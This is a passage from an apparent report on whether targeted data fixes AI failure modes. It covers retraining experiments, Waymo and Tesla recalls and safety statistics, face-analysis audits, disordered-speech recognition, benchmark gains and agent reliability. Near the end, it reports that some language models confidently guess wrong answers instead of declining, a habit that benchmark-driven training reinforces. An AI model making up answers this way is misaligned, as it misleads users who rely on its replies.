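Machine-written data can lower a model's accuracy. He et al. compared their method with a program that automatically rephrased the sentences in the ten worst groups. The program reduced accuracy in those groups from 60.6 to 53.3 percent and overall accuracy from 93.5 to 86.5 percent. In one group, accuracy fell from 76 to 26 percent. They also cite Ribeiro and Lundberg's earlier finding that carelessly adding data for one subgroup can drastically reduce accuracy on others.

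Liu and colleagues' auditor also had mixed results. Its questions improved the target model's understanding of diagrams, but the model's score fell as the number of newly generated diagrams grew, probably because the image generator draws diagrams badly. On a task of pointing out an object in a picture, the questions made the model worse, while small edits to the images helped. A kind of data that repairs one weakness can worsen another, so a team has to test each kind of data on each weakness.

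### Finding the shared cause

Group repair works only if failures share a cause and a developer can identify it. He and colleagues tested ways of finding such groups before collecting any data. They trained the model on half of each group and measured accuracy on the other half. If the members of a group fail for the same reason, training on some should help with the rest. For the sentence pairs, the average changes were:

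| How they formed the groups | Change on unseen members | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.07 points | −0.02 points |
| By similarity according to a general-purpose language model | +0.13 points | −0.11 points |
| By similarity according to the model under repair | +2.8 points | +0.17 points |

The useful groups of sentences were those that the failing model represented in a similar way. Sentences that are similar in a general sense evidently don't fail for the same reason. This is a problem for a developer who sorts complaints by topic, because the topic may have little to do with the cause.

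Sorting by the correct answer as well produced groups that looked even better. On the film reviews, accuracy on unseen members of a group rose by 13 points, but overall accuracy fell by 19. Each group contained only positive or only negative reviews, so the model had most likely just learned to give that answer more often. Similarly, the driving model of Luo and colleagues avoided pedestrians by braking indiscriminately.

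Some data sets had no groups that could be repaired. For pairs of questions from Quora, repairs did too much damage elsewhere no matter how the groups were formed. The labels were inconsistent, since "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were marked as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were not. More data labeled this way can't help until someone corrects the labels.

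AI models can propose causes for failures, but their accuracy varies. Gupta and colleagues tested their method on videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already recorded the causes. The best model's explanation agreed with the experts' in 76 percent of simulated cases and 57 percent of real ones. Sorting the explanations for the simulated failures recovered all eight of the experts' failure modes. The method therefore seems better at finding common causes than at explaining a particular accident. When a failure has happened only once, the developer has only that one explanation to go on, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it may be plausible but wrong.

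A correctly identified failure mode is useful even without retraining. Gupta and colleagues gave a list of known failure modes to a separate AI model that watched dashcam videos for signs of an impending crash. Its score, which penalises both missed crashes and false alarms, rose from 54 to 71 out of 100, and from 70 to 78 on videos from another source. Adding a monitor like this doesn't change the driving system, so it can't cause regressions there, although false alarms are still a drawback. The average warning came 0.6 seconds before the crash, which is enough time for automatic braking to begin but too little for most people to react.

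## Driverless cars on public roads

Tesla and Waymo have run the data collection loop on public roads for years, and regulators publish some of the failures. Outsiders can therefore track a particular fault after a company announces a fix, which few laboratory studies allow. However, most of the numbers come from the companies themselves, and the miles they are based on differ between cities and years.

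### Collecting rare cases from a fleet

Tesla's advantage is the number of customers' cars it can collect from. Karpathy, who was still at the company, explained the method in a talk at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2021. His example was a network that had to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, because Tesla was dropping radar. A round went like this:

1. Engineers sent a trained network to customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which it ran silently beside the software in use and controlled nothing.
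2. Small programs called triggers looked for signs of trouble, such as a camera and a radar that disagreed about a vehicle's speed. When a trigger fired, the car sent Tesla a short clip.
3. A larger network labelled the clip and people checked the result. This network had the benefit of hindsight, since it is easier to say how far away a lorry was after watching what it did next.
4. The engineers added the clips to the training set, trained again and sent out the next version.

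The team wrote 221 triggers, went through seven rounds and ended up with about a million ten-second clips.

Each trigger encodes a guess about how the network might fail. A mismatch between two sensors is a useful trigger because nobody has to know in advance what causes it. More specific triggers are limited in the same way as Attenberg and Provost's searchers, who find only the examples they can think of. Silent running also hides the consequences of a decision. When a shadow version decides to brake, the car doesn't act on that decision, so engineers can't see how the driver behind would have reacted.

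Waymo has far fewer cars, with about 2,000 in its commercial fleet in August 2025. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in an interview that year that the fleet encounters events every week or month that a person might encounter once in a lifetime. For rarer events, the company relies heavily on simulation. In a 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. In February 2026 Waymo presented a newer simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model, that can generate scenes such as tornadoes and flooded streets.

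Engineers can run a rare event thousands of times in a simulator, but only if someone thinks to include it. They must also model other road users' behaviour accurately, which is hardest for events that few cameras have recorded.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

A fleet that drives n miles without a particular kind of failure may still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is r per mile, the chance of no such failure in n miles is e^(−rn), the same survival formula that applies to an undiscovered software fault. This chance drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

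*Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads. The last column below uses a stricter test than a clean record. It shows how many miles a fleet must drive to measure its own rate to within 20 percent, if that rate is about the same as the human one. That takes about 96 events, because the random error in a count grows only with its square root.

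| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A single death along the way raises the first figure from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

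Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If each drove 150 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 13 months, which was not feasible in 2016 but is now. But the company would change its software many times in that period, and a clean record is strictly evidence only about the version that drove those miles. Counting the old miles towards a new version assumes that the update caused no regressions.

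Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications* that rarity also makes learning harder, a problem they call the "curse of rarity". Nearly every mile a car drives contains no dangerous event, so it contributes almost nothing to learning how to handle one, and random variation between batches of data swamps the small signal that remains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a related argument about noise from common cases. If an event occurs once in a million miles, a hundred million miles give about 100 examples, and random error alone still leaves the estimated rate uncertain by about 10 percent either way, or 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. If engineers then halve the rate, they need twice the miles to judge the next improvement as precisely.

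Liu and Feng propose concentrating simulation on dangerous moments. If a simulator makes sudden cut-ins 1,000 times as common as they are on real roads, and engineers count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash, they get an unbiased estimate of the crash rate from far fewer miles. In earlier work with colleagues, the two reported that a method of this kind sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The method's weakness is that engineers must know how common cut-ins are on real roads to weight the crashes correctly. For the rarest events, measuring that frequency requires the many miles of driving that the method was supposed to avoid.

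In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a very long tail. In 2016 he had expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles, but the two figures refer to different things, and he didn't explain how he derived the newer one. In 10 billion miles, a situation that arises once in a billion miles would turn up about ten times, while one that arises once in 10 billion miles would have a 37 percent chance of never turning up. In Koopman's pessimistic case, where 100,000 surprises each occur once in 100 billion miles, the car would have met fewer than a tenth of them. Musk's figure is therefore enough if few situations are rarer than about one in a billion miles, but he offered no evidence that this is true.

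### Crash rates

Waymo's overall record looks very good. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company now claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. An earlier analysis by Waymo staff, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 percent interval, 87 to 99).

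The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over about 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers, and property damage claims were 88 percent lower. Claims data are useful because injured people have a strong reason to file a claim, whether or not the police wrote a report. However, Waymo employees co-wrote this study too.

Going from 85 to 95 percent fewer serious crashes would cut the remaining rate to a third of what it was, an improvement of about half a nine in Karpathy's terms. That would be a real trend if the two figures used the same definitions and the same kind of roads. However, serious crashes are so rare that one or two can change the result considerably. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the cars had one, the reduction would be 95 percent, but the data would be compatible with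 anything from 72 to 99.9 percent. Even the low end of that range means the cars crash less than people do, but it takes much more data to tell whether they are improving, and how fast.

The 2025 comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo has since had some of its most awkward failures. A crash rate excludes failures that end without a crash, so it can be low and falling while a known fault keeps recurring. The school-bus violations and freeway incursions in Waymo's recall filings have so far ended without a crash.

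### Disengagements

California has a longer series of reports. Companies that test there with a person behind the wheel must report each disengagement, when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, Min and colleagues (2022) treated four companies' reports as failure records and fitted them with the reliability growth curves that software engineers use for ordinary programs.

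The method is sound if a disengagement means the same thing from one year to the next. Waymo's reports make that hard to believe:

| Year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,154 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 0.63 million | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 7,965 |

Measured reliability more than doubled in 2020 and then fell by nearly three quarters in a year, more likely because the testing changed than because the cars did. Waymo was expanding in San Francisco at the time, where more can go wrong per mile than in the suburbs. Companies also decide which takeovers to report, nervous drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones, and engineers send new software to places where they expect to learn something. As the best cars stop needing a driver, their miles drop out of the series.

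Tesla's robotaxi record has a similar problem. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, so crashes per mile under that arrangement reflect the car and the employee together. Nobody can work out how many crashes the employee prevented. A low crash rate would therefore not show that the car was ready to drive alone, and a high rate would be even more worrying because it occurred despite the supervision. The same problem applies to the billions of miles Tesla's customers have driven with its software, since those drivers are supposed to be watching the road.

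### The fire engine and the school bus

Average rates can't show whether fixing one failure also prevents related ones. Chang and colleagues try to assess this using two Tesla failures, the fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire engine and the 2025 test near a school bus. They infer that Tesla patched the first failure as a single case and that the patch did not generalize to the second.

The patch is an assumption, and the known history doesn't support it well. Tesla released an update that made Autopilot look for the flashing lights of emergency vehicles at night, but that was in September 2021, well before the crash. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation that included crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars. The remedy added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive. It was never meant to teach the car about fire engines, so nothing can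 be concluded from its failure to teach the car about school buses.

The two events also differ in what the car had to do. A fire engine parked across a lane is an obstacle, and the car failed by hitting it. In the test, the car drove past the bus's extended stop arm, a legal signal whose meaning a driver has to know, and hit a child-sized dummy that came into the road. A network could learn to handle one of these situations perfectly and still fail in the other. The test came from the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software and whose founder runs a software company that supplies carmakers. That is no reason to disbelieve the video, but the group chose the scenario to make the car fail, so the test can't show how often the failure happens.

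Chang and colleagues may be right about how Tesla works, but their example can't establish this because it lacks a documented repair, a documented cause and the same product on both sides of the comparison. Waymo's recalls come closer to meeting all three requirements.

### School buses

The school-bus fault was a regression introduced by a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this account in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report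 25E084* (2025). The old feature had not caused this problem before it received the new predictions, so separate tests of the feature and the predictions could easily have missed the fault.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected what turned out to be the first known case. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month Waymo's engineers, who had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known case, which is fast compared with most of the software in this report.

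The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, reported five more violations in November after Waymo updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

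The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later incidents in detail, and the recalled fault did not cause it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

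Koopman's conditions for remote help include an assistant who understands the scene and seldom makes mistakes. Here the car detected that it was uncertain and requested help, but the assistant answered wrongly, so the containment failed. Changing how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying put would not have prevented this. If anyone later trained a model on the assistant's answers, this one would be a wrong label for a rare kind of case that has few correct ones.

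On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, recall query RQ26006, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo's reply, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), was that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, which can be true even if most of the incidents followed the update.

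The regulator's statement is less damning than it sounds because it compares two unequal periods. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. About eight months of school followed before the new inquiry. If the rate of incidents had not changed, 80 percent of them would have come after the fix. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so the actual share could be anything above half. The table shows what different shares would imply for the number of incidents per school month. The last column covers the possibility, suggested by Waymo's reply, that nearly all the later incidents took place in the first three months or so.

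| Share of incidents after the fix | Change in monthly rate if they are spread over eight school months | Change in monthly rate over the first three school months alone |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% lower | 31% lower |
| Two thirds | 50% lower | 33% higher |
| 80% | none | 2.7 times as high |
| 90% | 2.25 times as high | 6 times as high |

Months are still a crude measure of how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. Miles driven near schools would be the best stand-in. Waymo's fleet grew by nearly half between the December 2025 recall and the November 2026 recalls, so each column overstates the later period's rate per car, and probably per mile.

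Waymo's claim implies a large drop in citations. Before and during the update, the 12 citations came in just over seven weeks, or about seven a month. March to early November contains about four and a half months of school, and with no citations in that time, the 3/n rule puts the current rate below about 0.7 a month. That is roughly 90 percent lower or more, even without adjusting for the larger fleet. This is strong evidence of improvement if police and schools were still looking as hard as before. But citations include only violations that somebody recorded, passed on and acted on, and the gap between Austin's 23 incidents and Waymo's 12 citations suggests that counts can depend heavily on who does the counting.

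The November fix most likely repaired the cause it targeted and left other causes of the same violation in place. The distinction makes no difference to a child getting off a bus, but it matters a good deal for the loop. A team that counts school-bus violations as one failure mode will conclude that its repair failed, and may change the part that now works.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case looks worse for Waymo. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo reported in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026),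 that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of it, or both.

The measures taken in April therefore did not prevent the failures in May. This is the pattern Chang and colleagues were looking for, and here the dates and causes are known. Better information about planned closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign at a ramp, but it does much less for one that is already on the freeway and drives between two cones to avoid something else.

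Waymo's second attempt was much broader. The company stopped freeway driving again, and from 16 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there and gave remote assistants more ways to help. This comes close to a group repair because it addresses both causes and adds some containment for the cases that get through. Freeway service began returning on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software four days later.

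A little over four months later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesperson citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and reports the spokesperson's statement that the incidents followed corrective measures for similar ones in May. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. The company said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

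Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one about closed freeway lanes and the other about places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo filed the closed-lane recall after its cars had entered such lanes 11 times, and it did not yet have a final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

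The November problem had the same outcome as the one in June, a car driving along a freeway lane that workers had closed, but the cause may be different. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarises a statement in which Waymo described the November problem as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may inadvertently enter a closed lane and continue along it. That description does not include the reason. Perhaps the June software failed to recognise this particular closure, in which case the repair did not cover enough kinds of closure. Or perhaps the cars recognised it and entered for a reason other than the two the repair covered. Either way, the failure persisted after a repair that addressed two known causes and included extra safeguards.

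The repair may well have made the failure rarer, but the counts are little help in judging this because the entries are not independent events. The 13 entries in the June filing are from three dates, and the three from Burlingame are from one. Cars with the same software that reach the same cones on the same night will tend to make the same mistake, so seven entries can amount to a single failure. Three days with failures before the repair and at least one after it are too few to estimate a change in the rate, whatever the mileage. The 3/n rule has the same limitation because it also assumes that failures are independent.

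Before freeways reopen, California wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. For construction zones, exposure is more naturally counted in closures than in miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to pass about 3,000 different closures without entering any, because passing the same one repeatedly would prove very little. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, which is a safe way to build up that number but a slow one unless it seeks out roadworks.

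### Restricting where the cars drive

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway. Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA in May.

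This restriction required only one event and a few hours. It involved no retraining, so there was little risk of breaking something else. The drawback is lost service, which is small for flooded roads and considerable for freeways, where Waymo has now used the same remedy three times in a year. A company can keep its failure rate low this way indefinitely. But each restriction also reduces the cars' exposure to the situation they need to learn, and a low failure rate during the restriction doesn't show whether they could handle the road if allowed back.

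In several of these cases, the software seems to have detected the relevant hazard or signal but given priority to another goal. The car in the flood had detected the water. The recalled cars had stopped for the school bus before moving off, and some of the cars on the Bay Area freeway prioritized another hazard over the cones. In the recall over manual traffic control, Rivers reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If these cases share one failure mode, collecting more pictures of buses, cones and floodwater would not fix it, but changing how the software ranks its goals might fix several faults at once.

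That is a guess based on short descriptions. Waymo's engineers have the logs and could test it the way He and colleagues tested their groups, by checking whether a fix for some of the cases also helps with the rest.

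## Commercial AI systems before and after a known failure

Waymo's recalls give a date for each fix, but later failures are too few and too unevenly reported to calculate an error rate. Some commercial products allow a better comparison because outsiders can run the same test on the versions sold before and after a fault became public.

### Face analysis

The best-known case is software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), in April and May 2017. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of this set, compared with 4.4 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of the time.

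The products were wrong on 6 to 12 percent of all faces. The error rate was below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men and 21 to 35 percent for darker-skinned women. A benchmark with few darker-skinned women would have hidden most of this gap.

The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Megvii in 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

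| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft cut its errors on darker-skinned women by more than nine tenths, which is over one nine in Karpathy's terms, and IBM cut its errors by about half. The test set contains only about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's new error rate of 1.5 percent means about four misclassified faces, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4 percent. Even 4 percent would be a big improvement on the earlier 20.8 percent.

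In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, the two unnamed companies, performed much as the named ones had a year earlier. That suggests general progress in the field had not fixed the fault by itself, and that being named made a difference. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so either could have been improving quickly from a worse start.

### What the companies changed

IBM wrote at the time that AI systems are "only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos published similar statements. Raji and Buolamwini infer that the updates relied on more varied training data, but they could not tell what the new data contained or whether the companies had also changed their algorithms. The evidence that targeted data produced the improvements therefore comes mostly from the companies' own statements.

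Buolamwini and Gebru found that poor photographs did not fully explain the errors. In the South African portraits, which were the most consistent in pose and lighting, every one of Microsoft's mistakes was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers thought that skin colour might not be the whole explanation either, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the training data lacked. A company may not need to know which of these causes is responsible, because collecting many photographs of darker-skinned women covers all of them at once.

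The auditors kept their test set from the companies until after the second test, which makes it less likely that any of them trained on it. A company could still have rebuilt the set, because *Gender Shades* describes how to do so from parliamentary websites, and IBM did build its own version. On that version IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. The difference came at least partly from IBM counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. A customer who can send the uncertain faces to a person might see an error rate like IBM's, but one who needs the software to classify every face would see something closer to 17 percent.

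This is good evidence that developers can fix a known failure mode quickly when they want to, but we can learn very little from it about the long tail. Errors on photographs of darker-skinned women made up 61 to 72 percent of all errors in the first audit, so this was the most common kind of failure on the test, and such photographs are not hard to find. It is comparable to the first row in the invented chatbot's table, where one repair removes 40 percent of the failures.

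Finding data can still cause problems that an error rate doesn't measure. For its Diversity in Faces collection, IBM used photographs from Flickr that people had uploaded under open licences. Those people didn't know their photographs would end up in a face recognition dataset.

### A neighbouring task

Most public worry about these systems concerns a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software, examined 189 algorithms. NIST found that false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women.

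NIST's 2019 results show that a similar disparity was widespread in a closely related task more than a year after the first audit was widely reported. They don't show that the 2018 repairs failed, because NIST was not retesting the repaired products. The 2019 ratios describe only the algorithms NIST examined then, and developers have since submitted newer ones to its continuing tests.

In June 2020, during the protests over police violence in the United States, IBM shut down its face analysis service. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These decisions were a form of containment, withdrawing products or restricting who could use them. They came even though two of the three products named in the first audit had already shown large measured improvements, which fits Koopman's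 point that a better average may not be enough for people to accept the failures that remain.

### Speech recognition for people with speech disabilities

Speech recognition software has a similar gap. Developers train it mainly on typical speech, and it makes many more mistakes with people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

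The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois and supported by several large technology companies, was set up to collect the missing recordings. An early package contained recordings of 253 people with Parkinson's. AZoLifeSciences' *Novel Approach Enhances Speech Recognition for People with Neuromotor Disorders* (2024) reports that a system trained with the project's recordings had a word error rate of 23.7 percent, compared with 36.3 percent on the same test for a system trained only on people without Parkinson's.

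That is a reduction of about 35 percent, and it is better evidence for targeted data than the face audits because the researchers knew what had gone into each system. Error rates fell for almost everyone in the test set. Stuttering and unusually fast speech are less typical of Parkinson's, and people who spoke in these ways benefited only modestly. The improvement therefore extended to rarer kinds of speech, but it was smaller the more they differed from most of the recordings.

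By 2025 the project offered more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with a wider range of disabilities, and it held a public competition using the recordings. *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR*, by Gohider and Basir, describes the fourth-place entry, which had word error rates of 10.1 and 11.8 percent on the two parts of the test. These rates can't be compared directly with the 23.7 percent from the earlier study because the speakers and tests were different.

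Only 12 of the 22 valid entries had a lower word error rate than the baseline, OpenAI's general speech model Whisper large-v2, although the same recordings were available to every team. The right data evidently isn't enough if a team starts from a weaker model or trains it badly.

Recordings of other people are of limited help in recognizing very distinctive speech. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling* (2025), a case study of people with dysarthria (weak or poorly controlled speech muscles), compared training on typical speech, on other dysarthric speakers, on the individual alone, and on other dysarthric speakers followed by the individual. The last approach did best. It reached a word error rate of 36.4 percent with 128 of the person's own recordings, while training on the individual alone needed twice as many to reach 37.0 percent.

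In the study's best setup, the average word error rate fell from 71 to 32 percent. That could be a real improvement for someone whose phone recognized almost nothing they said, but about one word in three is still wrong. Each speaker is a separate failure mode in this long tail, so a single fix for the whole group removes only some of the errors, and every speaker then needs some individual work.

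All of these were research systems. The companies backing the project can use its recordings in their products, but the figures don't show how much commercial voice assistants have improved.

### Benchmark scores

The strongest case for optimism rests on how quickly language models have mastered difficult tests. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath set of mathematics problems, and the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

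The error rate therefore fell from about 95 percent to 2.4 percent in 14 months, a fortyfold reduction. In Karpathy's terms, this is a gain of 1.6 nines, a much faster pace than he recalled at Tesla. Results like this are evidence against the view that failures on hard and unusual problems can only be removed one at a time.

But the result doesn't show what targeted data collection achieved. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, developers also changed how large their models were, how they trained them and how long the models worked on a problem before answering. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was mathematics collected because earlier models were weak at mathematics. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without that data, as researchers have done with much smaller models in laboratory retraining studies.

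Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because a computer can often check the answers. A developer can therefore let a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the correct solutions without anyone labelling them. The robot gripper has the same advantage over the chatbot that misreads an acronym.

A few dozen problems can't measure rare failures. If a model answered 50 out of 50 problems correctly, its true failure rate on such problems could still be as high as 6 percent, by the 3/n rule. A rise from 5 percent to 97.6 percent shows that a model can now do something it couldn't do before, but tests this small can't show whether it succeeds 999 times in 1,000.

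### Guessing instead of declining to answer

Progress has been much less consistent on the problem of models making up an answer when they don't have a correct one, which developers have known about for as long as chatbots have existed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The rates below come from two of the firm's releases, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

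| Model | Developer | Share of unknown answers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

This rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't know that it answers wrongly instead of declining, which differs from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and answers 59 percent of the rest wrongly, giving 177 wrong answers. A second model knows only 400 but answers just 4 percent of the rest wrongly, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines 576 times. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A doctor checking a dose would want the second model, while someone looking for pub quiz ideas might prefer the first.

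I read the table as evidence that the fault can be fixed, at least on a test like this one, and that not every developer has made fixing it a priority. If a leading model can have a rate of 4 percent, a rate of 59 percent probably reflects training choices more than a limit of the technology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a plausible reason for those choices. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one with the same knowledge that sometimes declines to answer. Developers who train for benchmark scores therefore reinforce the fault.

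The figures are a snapshot of different models, so they don't show how fast any developer's rate is falling. They also concern declining to answer, which is a containment measure. There will always be rare facts that a model has not learned, and declining to answer makes those gaps far less harmful but doesn't fill them.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing an airline booking or repairing a program, and benchmarks normally report how often the agents succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead assessed how consistently, predictably, robustly and safely agents behave. It divided these four qualities into 12 measures, which it applied to 15 models on two benchmarks.

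It concludes that 24 months of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models that succeeded much more often were still inconsistent when they repeated a task, could do worse when the instructions were reworded, and were often poor at judging when they were likely to succeed.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or sometimes fails on any task. Suppose two agents each complete 80 percent of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, so a company can learn which tasks to give it. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task, so it will eventually fail at every task it repeats, and it has only a 33 percent chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row.

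Inconsistency also makes it harder to tell whether new training data has fixed a failure. When a failure occurs every time, one successful rerun after retraining is decent evidence of a repair. If it occurs in one run out of five, a single success is almost no evidence, because the old model also succeeded four times out of five. The team needs 14 successful runs in a row before it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate has dropped below one in five, and many more to show that it is close to zero. A team with thousands of open cases is unlikely to run that many tests for each one.

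The study dates from February 2026, and the leading models have changed since. The gap may have narrowed, but higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't show that it had.

### Replaying an attack

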